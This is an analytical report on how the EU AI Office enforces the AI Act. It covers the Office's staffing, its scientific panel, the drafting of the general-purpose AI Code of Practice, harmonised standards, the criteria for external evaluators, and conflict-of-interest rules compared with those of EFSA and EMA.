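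The Office has kept recruiting. In November 2025 it planned to hire another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. By Stan's count, the safety unit had 36 people in late July 2026. On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the Office was adding 38 people (McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Few of these recruits seem to have joined the safety unit straight away, since the New York Times put it at about 40 people in late September.

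Critics wanted far more staff. By early September, eight think tanks and dozens of experts had signed an open letter asking the Commission to expand the enforcement team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. The New York Times found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement, according to the 6 October newsletter in which Uuk relayed the newspaper's figure. In the same issue, Axel Voss, a German MEP from the Commission president's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. Voss had argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people between them.

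The Commission has responded by stressing the Office's growth and technical skills. When Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models, Virkkunen replied that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The difference between 36 and "over 40" may reflect different dates or ways of counting. In the autumn Virkkunen also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which could let the Office borrow some of the expertise it lacks.

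Neither figure is large for the job. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that overseeing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments struggle to provide. The European Commission has sought some of that expertise from contractors through a call for tenders that includes work on testing the safety and security of agents.

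### Why a small staff can help or hurt the panel

A short-staffed office has good reasons to rely on outside scientists. If nobody in the safety unit has studied a new kind of failure, officials may accept the panel's advice on trust, which gives the panel authority as well as influence. A small staff also has less time to steer the panel's 60 experts. Egeberg and Trondal found a similar pattern in Norway, where agency officials paid more attention to political leaders when the ministry above them had more staff working on their field. An understaffed AI Office might therefore leave the panel more freedom than its powers suggest.

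But someone has to read the advice, understand it and act on it. Suppose the panel sends two papers in the same week. One is a list of ten questions for a company that the Office is already investigating, and the other is a warning that a little-known model is dangerous and needs an evaluation. Officials can add the questions to a letter in an afternoon. The evaluation could occupy five specialists for two months, or ten person-months, which is more than a quarter of a 36-person unit's capacity for one month. Officials are therefore much more likely to delay acting on the second paper, even though it may be more important.

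A small staff probably favours advice that saves officials work over advice that creates it. The panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic saved work, which may be part of why they got through so quickly. An alert about a company that nobody was investigating would create work, and the Office could close it because it had no one to investigate, even if its relations with the panel were excellent.

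More staff with their own expertise would help the panel in some ways and weaken it in others. They would ask better questions, could tell a strong warning from a weak one, and would have time to follow up more warnings, including by testing the models concerned. But they would also need the panel less and could contradict it with more confidence, so the panel would lose some of the deference it gets from officials who know less than it does.

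## How do outside experts shape AI codes and standards?

Busy officials are most likely to use advice that saves them work, and a finished text saves them a lot of it. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce that risk, but it gives few details. In 2024 the AI Office asked 13 outside experts to supply those details in a voluntary code of practice. The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed about 20 months later, can suggest questions for the Office to ask companies, but the 13 experts wrote the main text that the Office uses to judge the answers.

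### How the Code was written

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest, according to the European Commission. The five chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One of the four working groups covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could speak at meetings, answer polls and send written comments, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text.

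The experts who drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice worked quickly. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues gave participants two weeks to comment, until 28 November. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions. The next draft appeared on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline, so the experts had to review about 17 submissions a day while also presenting their work to the AI Board and Parliament. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they warned that an unchanged passage was not necessarily settled, because they might not have got to it yet.

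The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned, and participants had until 30 March to respond. The final text was due in early May, but the experts delivered it on 10 July, just over three weeks before the companies' duties took effect.

This pace gave the drafters an advantage that is rare for advisers, who must persuade an official to change a text. A drafter's wording stays unless somebody objects and has time to argue for an alternative. The drafters also decide which comments to follow when hundreds of them contradict one another.

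### One provision through four versions

The rule on external evaluation, in which people outside a company test its model for dangerous abilities, shows how far the drafters could go beyond the AI Act. One of the Act's recitals mentions "internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice to the company. In the first draft of the code, the drafters told companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out at the time that the Act did not provide for this.

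The drafters acknowledged that they had unresolved questions about outside testing. They asked participants when it would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how the Code should account for the evaluation industry's immaturity.

| Version | What it expected of companies |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Sufficient independent testing before release, and access for independent researchers afterwards "as appropriate" |
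| Second draft, December 2024 | Time, engineering help, a computing budget and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Separate measures on outside assessment before and after release, with qualifications for assessors |
| Final text, July 2025 | Independent external evaluation in addition to the company's own, with two exemptions |

Industry objected that the second draft's terms of access went far beyond normal practice. The third draft narrowed the role of third-party evaluations and dropped the numerical performance indicators, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, still asked the drafters to encourage outside assessment instead of requiring it. It argued that the science of evaluation was young, few people were qualified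 to do it, and the Act allowed companies to test internally. By contrast, *Position Statement* (2025), from the Berlin think tank interface, called stringent third-party assessments vital.

The final text kept the requirement. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an appendix to the safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

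Comparing the lobby submission with the final Code is one way to judge who influenced the provision. Under the submission's proposal, the Code would have encouraged outside assessment only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors were available. The first and third conditions closely resemble the final exemptions. The second is missing from the final text. It would have mattered most, because the largest developers employ many of the world's best evaluators and nearly all of them could have claimed that they needed no outside help.

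The drafters therefore won on the principle, and industry won some concessions on the exceptions. It is uncertain how much this submission contributed to those concessions, because the third draft had already narrowed the requirement before anyone could comment on it. The drafters did not invent the idea, either. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, note that 16 companies had promised that spring to consider results from internal and external evaluations. But promising to consider results is much weaker than committing to obtain them, and the AI Act alone would not have closed that gap. The requirement is better evidence of expert influence than the scientific panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the law's wording shows what would have applied without the drafters.

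The clause has since come up in enforcement. The AI Office's first requests for information, sent in August 2026, covered access for outside evaluators among other subjects. The Code's choice of dangers has also lasted. Signatories must all assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters kept manipulation on the compulsory list, although the lobby submission had asked them to remove it. In November 2026 the scientific panel discussed much the same four subjects when it planned its first work on evaluations, so earlier experts had partly set its agenda.

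### Complaints about access and dilution

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), three weeks before the first draft appeared. In spring 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that these workshops gave the largest companies privileged access, while campaign groups were limited to crowded online meetings.

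Meeting the providers separately made sense because only they knew how their models were trained and tested, and the Code would be useless if they could not carry it out or refused to sign it. The chairs had also taken some steps to open up the process before the two groups complained. They had minutes taken at the workshops and promised to share them with all participants. With the third draft, they also planned extra workshops for civil society and firms that build products on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The minutes let outsiders see what the companies had asked for, but the extra workshops came in the last round, when the Code's structure was largely fixed.

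The other dispute was about the Code's substance. Industry groups largely found it too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters too deferential to technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

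The chairs had defended their approach in the first draft by promising measures proportionate to the risk and to the size of the company. With the third, they stressed the need to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology changes. That argument addresses a company's worry about rigid rules better than a campaigner's worry about discrimination. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless judged that the safety and security chapter went "far beyond current industry practices".

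Both sides had reason to complain whatever the text contained, so their complaints do not prove that the drafters found the right balance. The companies also had leverage that campaigners lacked, because they could refuse to sign. A drafter who expects a refusal may soften a clause before anyone asks, and the same problem makes it hard to measure the influence of experts on EMA or EFSA. Early drafts help with this problem, since the second draft's "non-restrictive" access shows what the experts had been willing to demand before the companies responded.

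### Who signed, and what signing does

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. The Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules through an implementing act if no adequate code was ready by then. This probably made companies more willing to accept the experts' code, since the Commission's rules might have been stricter and would have been compulsory.

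About two dozen companies signed the Code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Meta refused. The company said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show by other means that they do. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

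The July 2026 amendments changed how such codes gain official standing. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, on which the member states would vote. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed that option. The Commission now assesses a code with the AI Board's advice and publishes its conclusion. The legislators reasoned that a formal act was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

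That description is legally accurate but understates the Code's practical effect, because most leading developers have promised to follow it. Outside experts can now draft a text, and the Commission can recognise it, without a binding vote by governments at any stage. This route is easier than comitology for experts who have the Commission's support, but it gives the public fewer chances to hold anyone responsible for the choices in the text.

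### How the standards committee works

The first draft described the Code as a bridge until Europe has harmonised standards for general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, the Act relies on standards from the start. A *harmonised standard* is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Signing the Code does not give a company this presumption.

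CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. National standards bodies send delegations to the committee and nominate the experts who write the drafts in its working groups. A finished draft goes out for public comment in every member country. The working group deals with the comments, the national bodies vote, and the Commission checks the result against the law before listing it.

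Most of the experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours organisations that can spare a specialist for several years. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. European consumer groups and trade unions can take part and comment but cannot vote. International texts can also enter the process through CEN's cooperation agreement with the International Organization for Standardization, where American and Chinese experts are active.

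Companies have some claim to these seats because they know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards. But the standards must also set how much bias or error is acceptable, which is both a technical and a political choice. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. Officials who disliked an EFSA opinion could at least answer it with reasons, but citizens who dislike a standard may not know that anyone made a choice, because the standard looks like engineering and companies usually have to buy a copy to read it.

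The committee missed its deadline by a wide margin. It had started work more than a year before the Act was final, so the requirements kept changing while the experts drafted. It also had to work by consensus and cover fundamental rights, a subject product engineers have little experience with. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote if the national bodies had approved a draft at the comment stage. This should save months, but it gives fewer people more control over the wording.

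### How late standards changed the law

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Companies complained that they would have to comply before they knew what compliance required. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025, explanatory memorandum). The duties would have applied some months after the Commission confirmed that enough support existed, with a final date in case the standards never came.

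This plan would have given members of the standards committee an unusual power to influence when the law applied as well as how companies could meet it. A company that wanted more time would have had a reason to drag out the drafting. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date after the amendment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
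| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Because the dates are fixed, a further delay to the standards would not benefit companies legally, though they could ask for another amendment, citing this one as a precedent. According to the amendment, late standards and the slow creation of national authorities caused the postponement. The committee therefore helped change the law by missing its deadline, which no theory of expert influence really accounts for. If it had delivered the standards in 2025 as planned, the case for a delay would have been much weaker, though industry would probably still have asked for one.

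Scientific advice seems to have played little part in the decision. The Commission made the proposal before it had appointed the scientific panel or the Advisory Forum. It drew on its consultations, including 513 responses to a call for evidence in autumn 2025, and otherwise relied mainly on internal analysis. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature". But a 16-month delay matters to someone whom a biased recruitment system rejects in 2027.

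The amendment also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for documents that help manufacturers meet the AI Act and older product laws together. Manufacturers have a strong interest in seeing the standards finished. Some product laws let them assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. They can use that option only if standards or official specifications cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise, they need an outside body to check the product.

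The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It puts the AI Office in charge of many more AI systems and gives it stronger tools to supervise them. Officials can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that obstructs it, and can recover the cost of its work from companies that break the rules. These tools apply to finished systems, while the Office's powers over the underlying models stay in a separate section of the Act.

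Several of the new provisions create work for outside experts. The Office may appoint independent specialists and auditors to help it monitor systems. It is also responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale, but must delegate this to *notified bodies*, organisations that national authorities have approved to test products. An office with too few specialists will therefore rely on outsiders' judgement more often, and needs a way to tell whose judgement is good.

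### Experts who define expertise

The Code's rule on external evaluation left open who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. On 12 June 2026, the AI Office invited organisations and individuals to apply for a workshop on that question, with a deadline nine days later. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office looked for applicants with experience in high-quality evaluations or a record of "thought leadership" on the subject. Members of its existing network of evaluators could largely rely on that membership when applying.

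The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the workshop on 15 July. The Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and the participants suggested clarifications and criteria for financial and managerial independence. On 21 October, the European Commission published a report on the workshop and *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which states that evaluators should know the relevant field of risk, be skilled at testing, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office describes its position as provisional.

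Some of those who commented on the scoring system will presumably be scored under it. That is hard to avoid when so few people have experience testing models, and officials without it would write worse criteria. But established evaluators could, even in good faith, come to treat their own methods and career paths as the definition of competence. A similar argument had arisen over the third draft of the Code, when the lobby submission objected to naming a doctorate among the qualifications for companies' internal evaluation teams because security engineers often run such tests.

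Good credentials do not guarantee a good test either. In 2024, Paskov and colleagues proposed standards for evaluations. They wanted results to be accurate in the test setting (*internal validity*), predict behaviour outside it (*external validity*) and stay the same when someone repeats the test (*reproducibility*). They also wanted tests that other organisations could easily run on their own equipment (*portability*). In one of their examples, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests. Users could cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the result was a poor guide to the danger, and a highly qualified evaluator could make the same mistake.

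Paskov and colleagues suggested a standing task force of independent researchers, attached to the scientific panel or the Advisory Forum, to keep updating these standards as models changed. The panel has a mandate to help develop evaluation methods, so it could still take on this work. A scoring system for evaluators is quicker to set up, but it is much more useful to the AI Office for deciding whom to trust than for judging when a result is sound.

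How strictly the Office judges evaluators' independence will also affect how often models are evaluated externally. Suppose ten organisations can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and the Office accepts only those that earn less than a fifth of their income from any one developer. If only four qualify and all are busy, a developer that started looking for an evaluator early can use the Code's exemption to release its model without outside evaluation. A looser rule would let more organisations do the testing, but some would depend on the developer for most of their income. The Office could ease the problem by paying evaluators itself, or by asking developers to show whom they approached and on what terms.

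The new criteria will cover only evaluators that developers engage. The call for participants expressly excluded the scientific panel and the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations, and both have separate rules on competence and independence.

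## Who counts as an independent expert on AI risk?

The scientific panel's members must also be independent of AI developers, but the people who know the most advanced models best have usually learned about them with a developer's help. Companies keep their models' weights, training records and unreleased versions to themselves, so a researcher who wants to study these closely normally has to work for the company, accept its money or test the model under an agreement with it. The experience is useful to a regulator, but the connection to the company gives others a reason to doubt the researcher's advice.

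The panel may want to know whether a company's monitoring would catch a model that hides its actions. An engineer who helped build the monitoring knows where it is weak, but may still own shares in the company or want to defend the work. A professor who has used only the public version of the model has no such motive, but may have to rely on the company's description of the monitoring.

### The panel's rule

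Under Article 10 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel, a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during the term of office. The article qualifies this rule with the phrase "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

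The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omits that qualification. Read literally, the call would have excluded anyone with a paid chatbot subscription, which is a contract with a provider. The regulation avoids this absurd result, but the Commission then has to decide which contracts matter. A confidentiality agreement that still binds a former employee and a developer's contract with a member's employer, which the member has not signed, are harder cases.

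The ban has no cooling-off period, so a researcher who left an AI company in August 2025 could have applied to the panel before the deadline in mid-September.

For most other ties, the Commission relies on disclosure. Applicants had to declare jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and seats on advisory bodies from the previous five years, along with research support for themselves or their institution. They also had to declare patents, opinions they had defended in public, relevant interests of close relatives, and any current investment of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's field. None of these automatically disqualifies an applicant, but the Commission can reject applicants because of them, or appoint them and keep them out of certain meetings, drafts or votes.

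The Commission publishes each member's declaration for as long as the member serves, but asks search engines not to list it. Someone who searches for a member's name may therefore miss the declaration, though the Commission's page on the panel links to one file containing all the declarations.

These rules do not cover the Commission's other advisers. *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported objections to the choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the engineering company Siemens, as an adviser on industrial AI.

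### How EFSA and EMA handle the same ties

EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) is far more detailed. It sets a 25% limit on the private sector's share of the research funding an expert benefits from in a panel's field. If an expert benefits from €200,000 of such funding, €60,000 from the private sector (30%) would keep them off the panel, but €40,000 (20%) would not.

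The rules of the European Medicines Agency (2024), which it revised after recent court judgments, depend more on the medicine under discussion. An expert running a company's trial of one drug cannot take part in decisions on that drug or others for the same illness, but can work on unrelated medicines.

| Tie to a company in the field | AI Act's scientific panel | EFSA | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
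| Past job | Must declare; no automatic exclusion | Two-year wait, or five years for chairs | No work on that company's products for three years; cannot chair a committee |
| Current shares | Must declare above €10,000; no automatic exclusion | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Research funding | Must declare; no automatic exclusion | Not allowed above 25% of the relevant budget | Usually allowed, but not as rapporteur on that company's products |
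| Conflict on a single file | Commission decides case by case | Expert leaves the discussion | Expert leaves the discussion |

A professor who left a company a year ago and gets 30% of their research money from industry would fail EFSA's test on both counts. EMA would probably accept the professor but exclude them from work on the former employer's products. The Commission could appoint the same person to the AI panel without restriction, provided the professor had declared all their interests and the Commission saw no conflict.

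EFSA also bars experts from reviewing their own work, except for opinions that its own scientific groups have adopted. The regulation on the AI panel has no such explicit rule, and the panel may soon need one. Two of its members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped write the code of practice for general-purpose models. If the AI Office asked the panel whether the code's rules on evaluation were working, both would be reviewing their own work. They know the code's weak points better than most people do, but a company that disliked the panel's answer would object that they had helped write the code.

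EFSA and EMA can both hear from experts who fail the independence test. EFSA can invite them as "hearing experts", who present evidence and answer questions but cannot draft, vote or join the discussion of the opinion. EMA's "expert witnesses" have a similar role. The AI panel could use its stakeholder hearings in the same way, to learn from a company's engineers without giving them a vote.

EFSA also enforces its rules more actively. Twice a year it checks a random sample of declarations, and it can ask experts for their tax returns. If an expert has hidden a conflict of interest, EFSA can dismiss them, ban them for up to ten years and re-examine the opinions they worked on. The AI Office can dismiss a panel member, but the regulation does not require it to make regular checks.

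Strict rules reduce the number of experts available. According to Greens/EFA, which wanted tougher rules, EFSA once rejected a five-year cooling-off period for all experts because it expected to lose about twice as much expertise as under the two-year period. EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's association, made a similar objection to EMA's latest revision of its rules. Industry benefits when its own advisers remain eligible, but the concern is reasonable in a small field, and very few people have studied the most advanced AI models from the inside.

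### The Hopveus judgment

In July 2020 the Commission refused to authorise Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, after two negative opinions from EMA's committee. The manufacturer, D & A Pharma, had asked EMA to consult its standing advisory group on psychiatry before the second opinion. EMA assembled a separate group of experts instead. The company sued, arguing among other things that experts in this group had worked on rival products.

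The General Court dismissed the case in 2022, finding that the experts had complied with EMA's policy on competing interests and that the policy was enough to ensure impartiality. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-291/22 P / Judgment* (2024), the Commission and EMA argued that EMA was best placed to balance impartiality against expertise, and that its policy did so in great detail.

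On 14 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and annulled the refusal. The judges accepted that EMA has broad discretion, but held that it must apply its policy in line with the right to impartial treatment in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One expert's conflict of interest had made the whole procedure defective. The company did not have to prove that the expert had actually been biased (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products*, 2024). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024), overlapping roles are enough to compromise impartiality, even if the expert behaves properly. EMA's failure to consult the psychiatry group was a second defect.

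The judgment affected EMA's work within days. EMA's neurology group had met on 11 March, three days before the judgment, to give advice on the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. By 22 March EMA had annulled that advice because of possible conflicts of interest, which delayed the drug's approval, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*. This was apparently also the judgment that EMA's committee had to take into account when the Commission sent back its opinion on Translarna.

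LexisNexis' *CJEU annuls Commission refusal of conditional marketing authorisation* (2024) predicts that the judgment will cause difficulties in rare diseases, where most of the few qualified experts also work for drug companies. But the court does not treat every institutional link as a conflict. Agence Europe reported that, in a 2023 case about a bone marrow cancer drug, the court held that merely controlling a centre that met EMA's definition of a pharmaceutical company did not make a university hospital one, so the hospital's staff could advise EMA. That is reassuring for the AI panel's academics, since a university that builds and uses its own AI system may technically be a provider.

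The most important lesson of *Hopveus* for the AI panel is that following the written rule may not be enough. A member could meet every condition in Article 10 and still have consulted for a company's main rival until shortly before appointment. If that member then served as rapporteur on advice that led to a fine, the company could find the consultancy in the published declaration and argue that an outsider had good reason to doubt the procedure's impartiality.

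The chances of a legal challenge over a panel member's past would depend on how much the Commission had relied on the panel's advice. The Commission must obtain an opinion from EMA, so a defect in that opinion easily carries over into its decision, but the AI Office can act without the panel. If the AI Office's own staff had gathered the evidence and reached the same conclusion, the member's past would probably matter less. The panel's advice is therefore most open to legal challenge when officials accept it without checking, which is also when the panel has the most authority.

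Civil society groups saw this risk before the Commission had chosen any experts. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), cited *Hopveus* and urged the Commission to exclude experts with conflicts of interest. Article 68 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts, but ICCL thought managing them would be impossible because AI companies had invested so heavily in universities and think tanks. It suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

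ICCL also thought the Commission would easily find enough impartial academics. But the letter quotes a senior American official as saying that truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare. If the official is right, a panel of 60 people with no industry ties would probably include few who had worked closely with the most advanced models.

### Who is on the panel

The European Commission's official list gives one nationality for each member. By that count, 47 of the 60 are EU nationals, and every member state has at least one. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each, the maximum. Six countries have two and the other 14 have one. Iceland and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU, have one each.

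At least four-fifths of the panel's 60 members, or 48, must be nationals of EU or EEA countries, and 49 are. The other 11 come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (two each) and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each).

According to the Commission, the panel members who do not work at universities come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Announcements by members' institutions show how closely connected the field is. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, says ten of its affiliates are on the panel. The panel also includes three current members of one University of Cambridge research centre, including the panel's chair, and two former members of the centre.

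The AI panel also differs from food safety panels in including people from civil society, whereas EFSA (2024) excludes employees of NGOs as well as of industry. An employee of a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules may have no financial tie to any developer but still have a stake in the panel's conclusions. The Commission's more open approach makes sense for AI because small non-profits do much of the work on testing dangerous capabilities. But it means the panel's rule guards against commercial interests much better than against political commitments.

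Donors can also tie experts to AI companies less directly. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the United Nations' AI panel had close ties to funders who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's rule on contracts with providers would not normally cover a grant from such a funder, but applicants to the EU panel had to declare support from non-profit bodies with an interest in AI, so the public could at least find out about the grant.

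### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance or working conditions could object that the selection favours people who worry about future catastrophes. The call for applications partly supports this objection. It listed eight areas of expertise, and candidates needed only one. Two of the areas mentioned fundamental rights or discrimination, among many other subjects. Other areas were devoted entirely to cyber attacks, the security of AI companies, the measurement of computation, and emerging dangers such as models that deceive people or copy themselves.

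The subjects of the panel's special meeting in October suggest the same thing. The balance of members also matters for alerts. An alert needs 31 votes, so specialists in present harms may have to persuade many colleagues from other fields to send one.

The panel works mainly on general-purpose models and their systemic risks, which justifies an emphasis on dangerous capabilities. A biased recruitment tool usually falls under the separate rules for high-risk systems, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum. But systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights and society, so the panel's focus does not justify neglecting everything else.

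The list of members suggests that the panel has neglected neither catastrophic nor social risks. It includes Mantas Mazeika (CAIS, 2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation known for its work on catastrophic risks. Other members are the legal scholars Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard, the philosopher Judith Simon, who works on the ethics of technology, and Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies how misinformation spreads. According to the European Commission, the panel's initial work plans also include "socio-technical risks".

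Many members could also belong to both camps, because the same skills often apply to both subjects. Someone who can tell whether a test really measures a model's ability to deceive may be equally able to tell whether one measures bias. Choosing which test to run first is more political, and the AI Office has a large say in it.

### Do national quotas cost expertise?

AI research is concentrated in a few countries, so a rule that gives nearly every European country a seat could exclude stronger candidates from elsewhere. As a rough estimate from the official list, the rule can explain at most 16 appointments. These are the 14 members who are the only nationals of their EU country, plus the members from Iceland and Norway. The rule does not explain appointments from countries with two or three members, because the Commission chose more of their nationals than it required.

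The true number is probably lower, since the Commission would have chosen some of the 16 anyway. One of them is the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the only Irish member. The Commission could also have left a country without a seat if no suitable candidate had applied or if the panel would otherwise have lacked important expertise. Liechtenstein, the third non-EU country in the EEA, has no member.

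The limits on numbers may have excluded more expertise. Seven countries reached the maximum of three experts, and the list does not show how good their fourth candidates were. The four-fifths rule had less effect than it might seem, because the Commission could have appointed one more person from outside the EEA and did not.

Nationality also doesn't reliably show where people work. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who count as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. A Spaniard and an Italian at the Cambridge centre count towards the European share.

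One argument for the quotas is that national authorities may ask the panel for help, and governments may accept its advice more readily if it does not come from a few large countries. But a seat does not guarantee much influence. On EMA's main committee, for example, rapporteurships are shared unevenly. The Commission chooses the AI panel's rapporteurs partly for their expertise, so it can give the hardest files to the strongest specialists whatever their nationality. The quotas matter more when the panel votes on an alert, because every member's vote counts equally.

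### Do conflict rules change the advice?

The best evidence on whether financial ties bias experts comes from American medicine. In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, analysed 15 years of votes by nearly 1,400 members of the FDA's advisory committees. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had about one and a half times the odds of voting for its product as members with no ties. Those who also had ties to its competitors showed no clear bias. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind. Still, the result suggests that the AI Office should worry more about an expert with ties to only one developer than about one with ties to several.

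Disclosing a conflict of interest may do little good on its own. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more if the researchers disclosed the incentive, perhaps because they felt the people they advised had been warned, and those people did not allow enough for the exaggeration. Scientists with reputations to protect may behave better than volunteers in a laboratory, and officials can ask a second expert. But the experiment is a reason to doubt that a published declaration is a good substitute for keeping a member with a conflict off a file.

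Researchers could test this on the AI panel by comparing members' declared interests with their votes on alerts. They would need the panel's cooperation, because the regulation does not require the secretariat to publish how each member voted.

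## Do international AI science panels influence regulators?

Yoshua Bengio, a member of the AI Act's scientific panel, also leads two international groups that assess AI risk. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The Commission has no duty to consult either group, so their work affects how regulators treat AI companies only if officials choose to use it.

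### Who writes the reports

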